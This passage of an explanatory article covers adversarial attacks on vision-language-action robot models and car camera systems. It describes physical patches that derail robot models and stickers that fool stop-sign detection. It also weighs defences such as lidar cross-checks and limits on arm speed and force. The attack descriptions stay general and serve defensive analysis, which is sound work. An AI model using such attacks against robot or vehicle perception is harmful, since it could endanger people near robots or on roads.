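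Vision-language-action models, a newer target for attacks, are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and output a robot's movements. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) placed a printed-style patch in the camera's view in a robot simulator. The patch disrupts the network's internal link between the image and the instruction, and an opponent can use it without knowing anything about the model's design or the robot arm. It made several leading models fail substantially more often, and their proposed defence reduced the damage.

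*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) extends physical attacks to models with different designs and confirms that the attacks work on real robots. This makes the simulated results harder to dismiss, although laboratory robots usually operate with a fixed camera in a controlled scene, which makes an attack easier.

These robots may be more exposed than cars. In a car, a tracker, a planner and other sensors can catch a misread image before it affects the brakes. A vision-language-action model turns images into movements in a single network, so there may be nothing to check its output against. A separate limit on the arm's speed and force would reduce the harm even if the attack went undetected.

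### From the laboratory to the road

The commercial tests show that an attack's high success rate against an academic network poorly predicts its success against a randomly chosen car. They are less reassuring about an opponent who can choose the car and try again. For the vulnerable stop-sign function, two of only six designs worked every time. Someone with access to that car model could have found a working sticker in an afternoon, then used it against other cars of that model with the same software. The researchers used attacks published between 2018 and 2022, so their results are better read as a minimum for what a determined opponent could do.

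An opponent could cause harm at a junction without machine learning by removing the stop sign, but people notice a missing sign and replace it. A sticker on the sign that affects only the software could stay in place for weeks, because human drivers would continue to stop.

How well a car resists such attacks depends largely on whether it can check its camera against another source. Lidar can confirm that a pedestrian is present whatever is printed on their coat, so hiding a person from the whole car is much harder than hiding them from one network. But a car without an up-to-date map or a signal from the road authority must rely on its camera alone to read a temporary speed limit sign.
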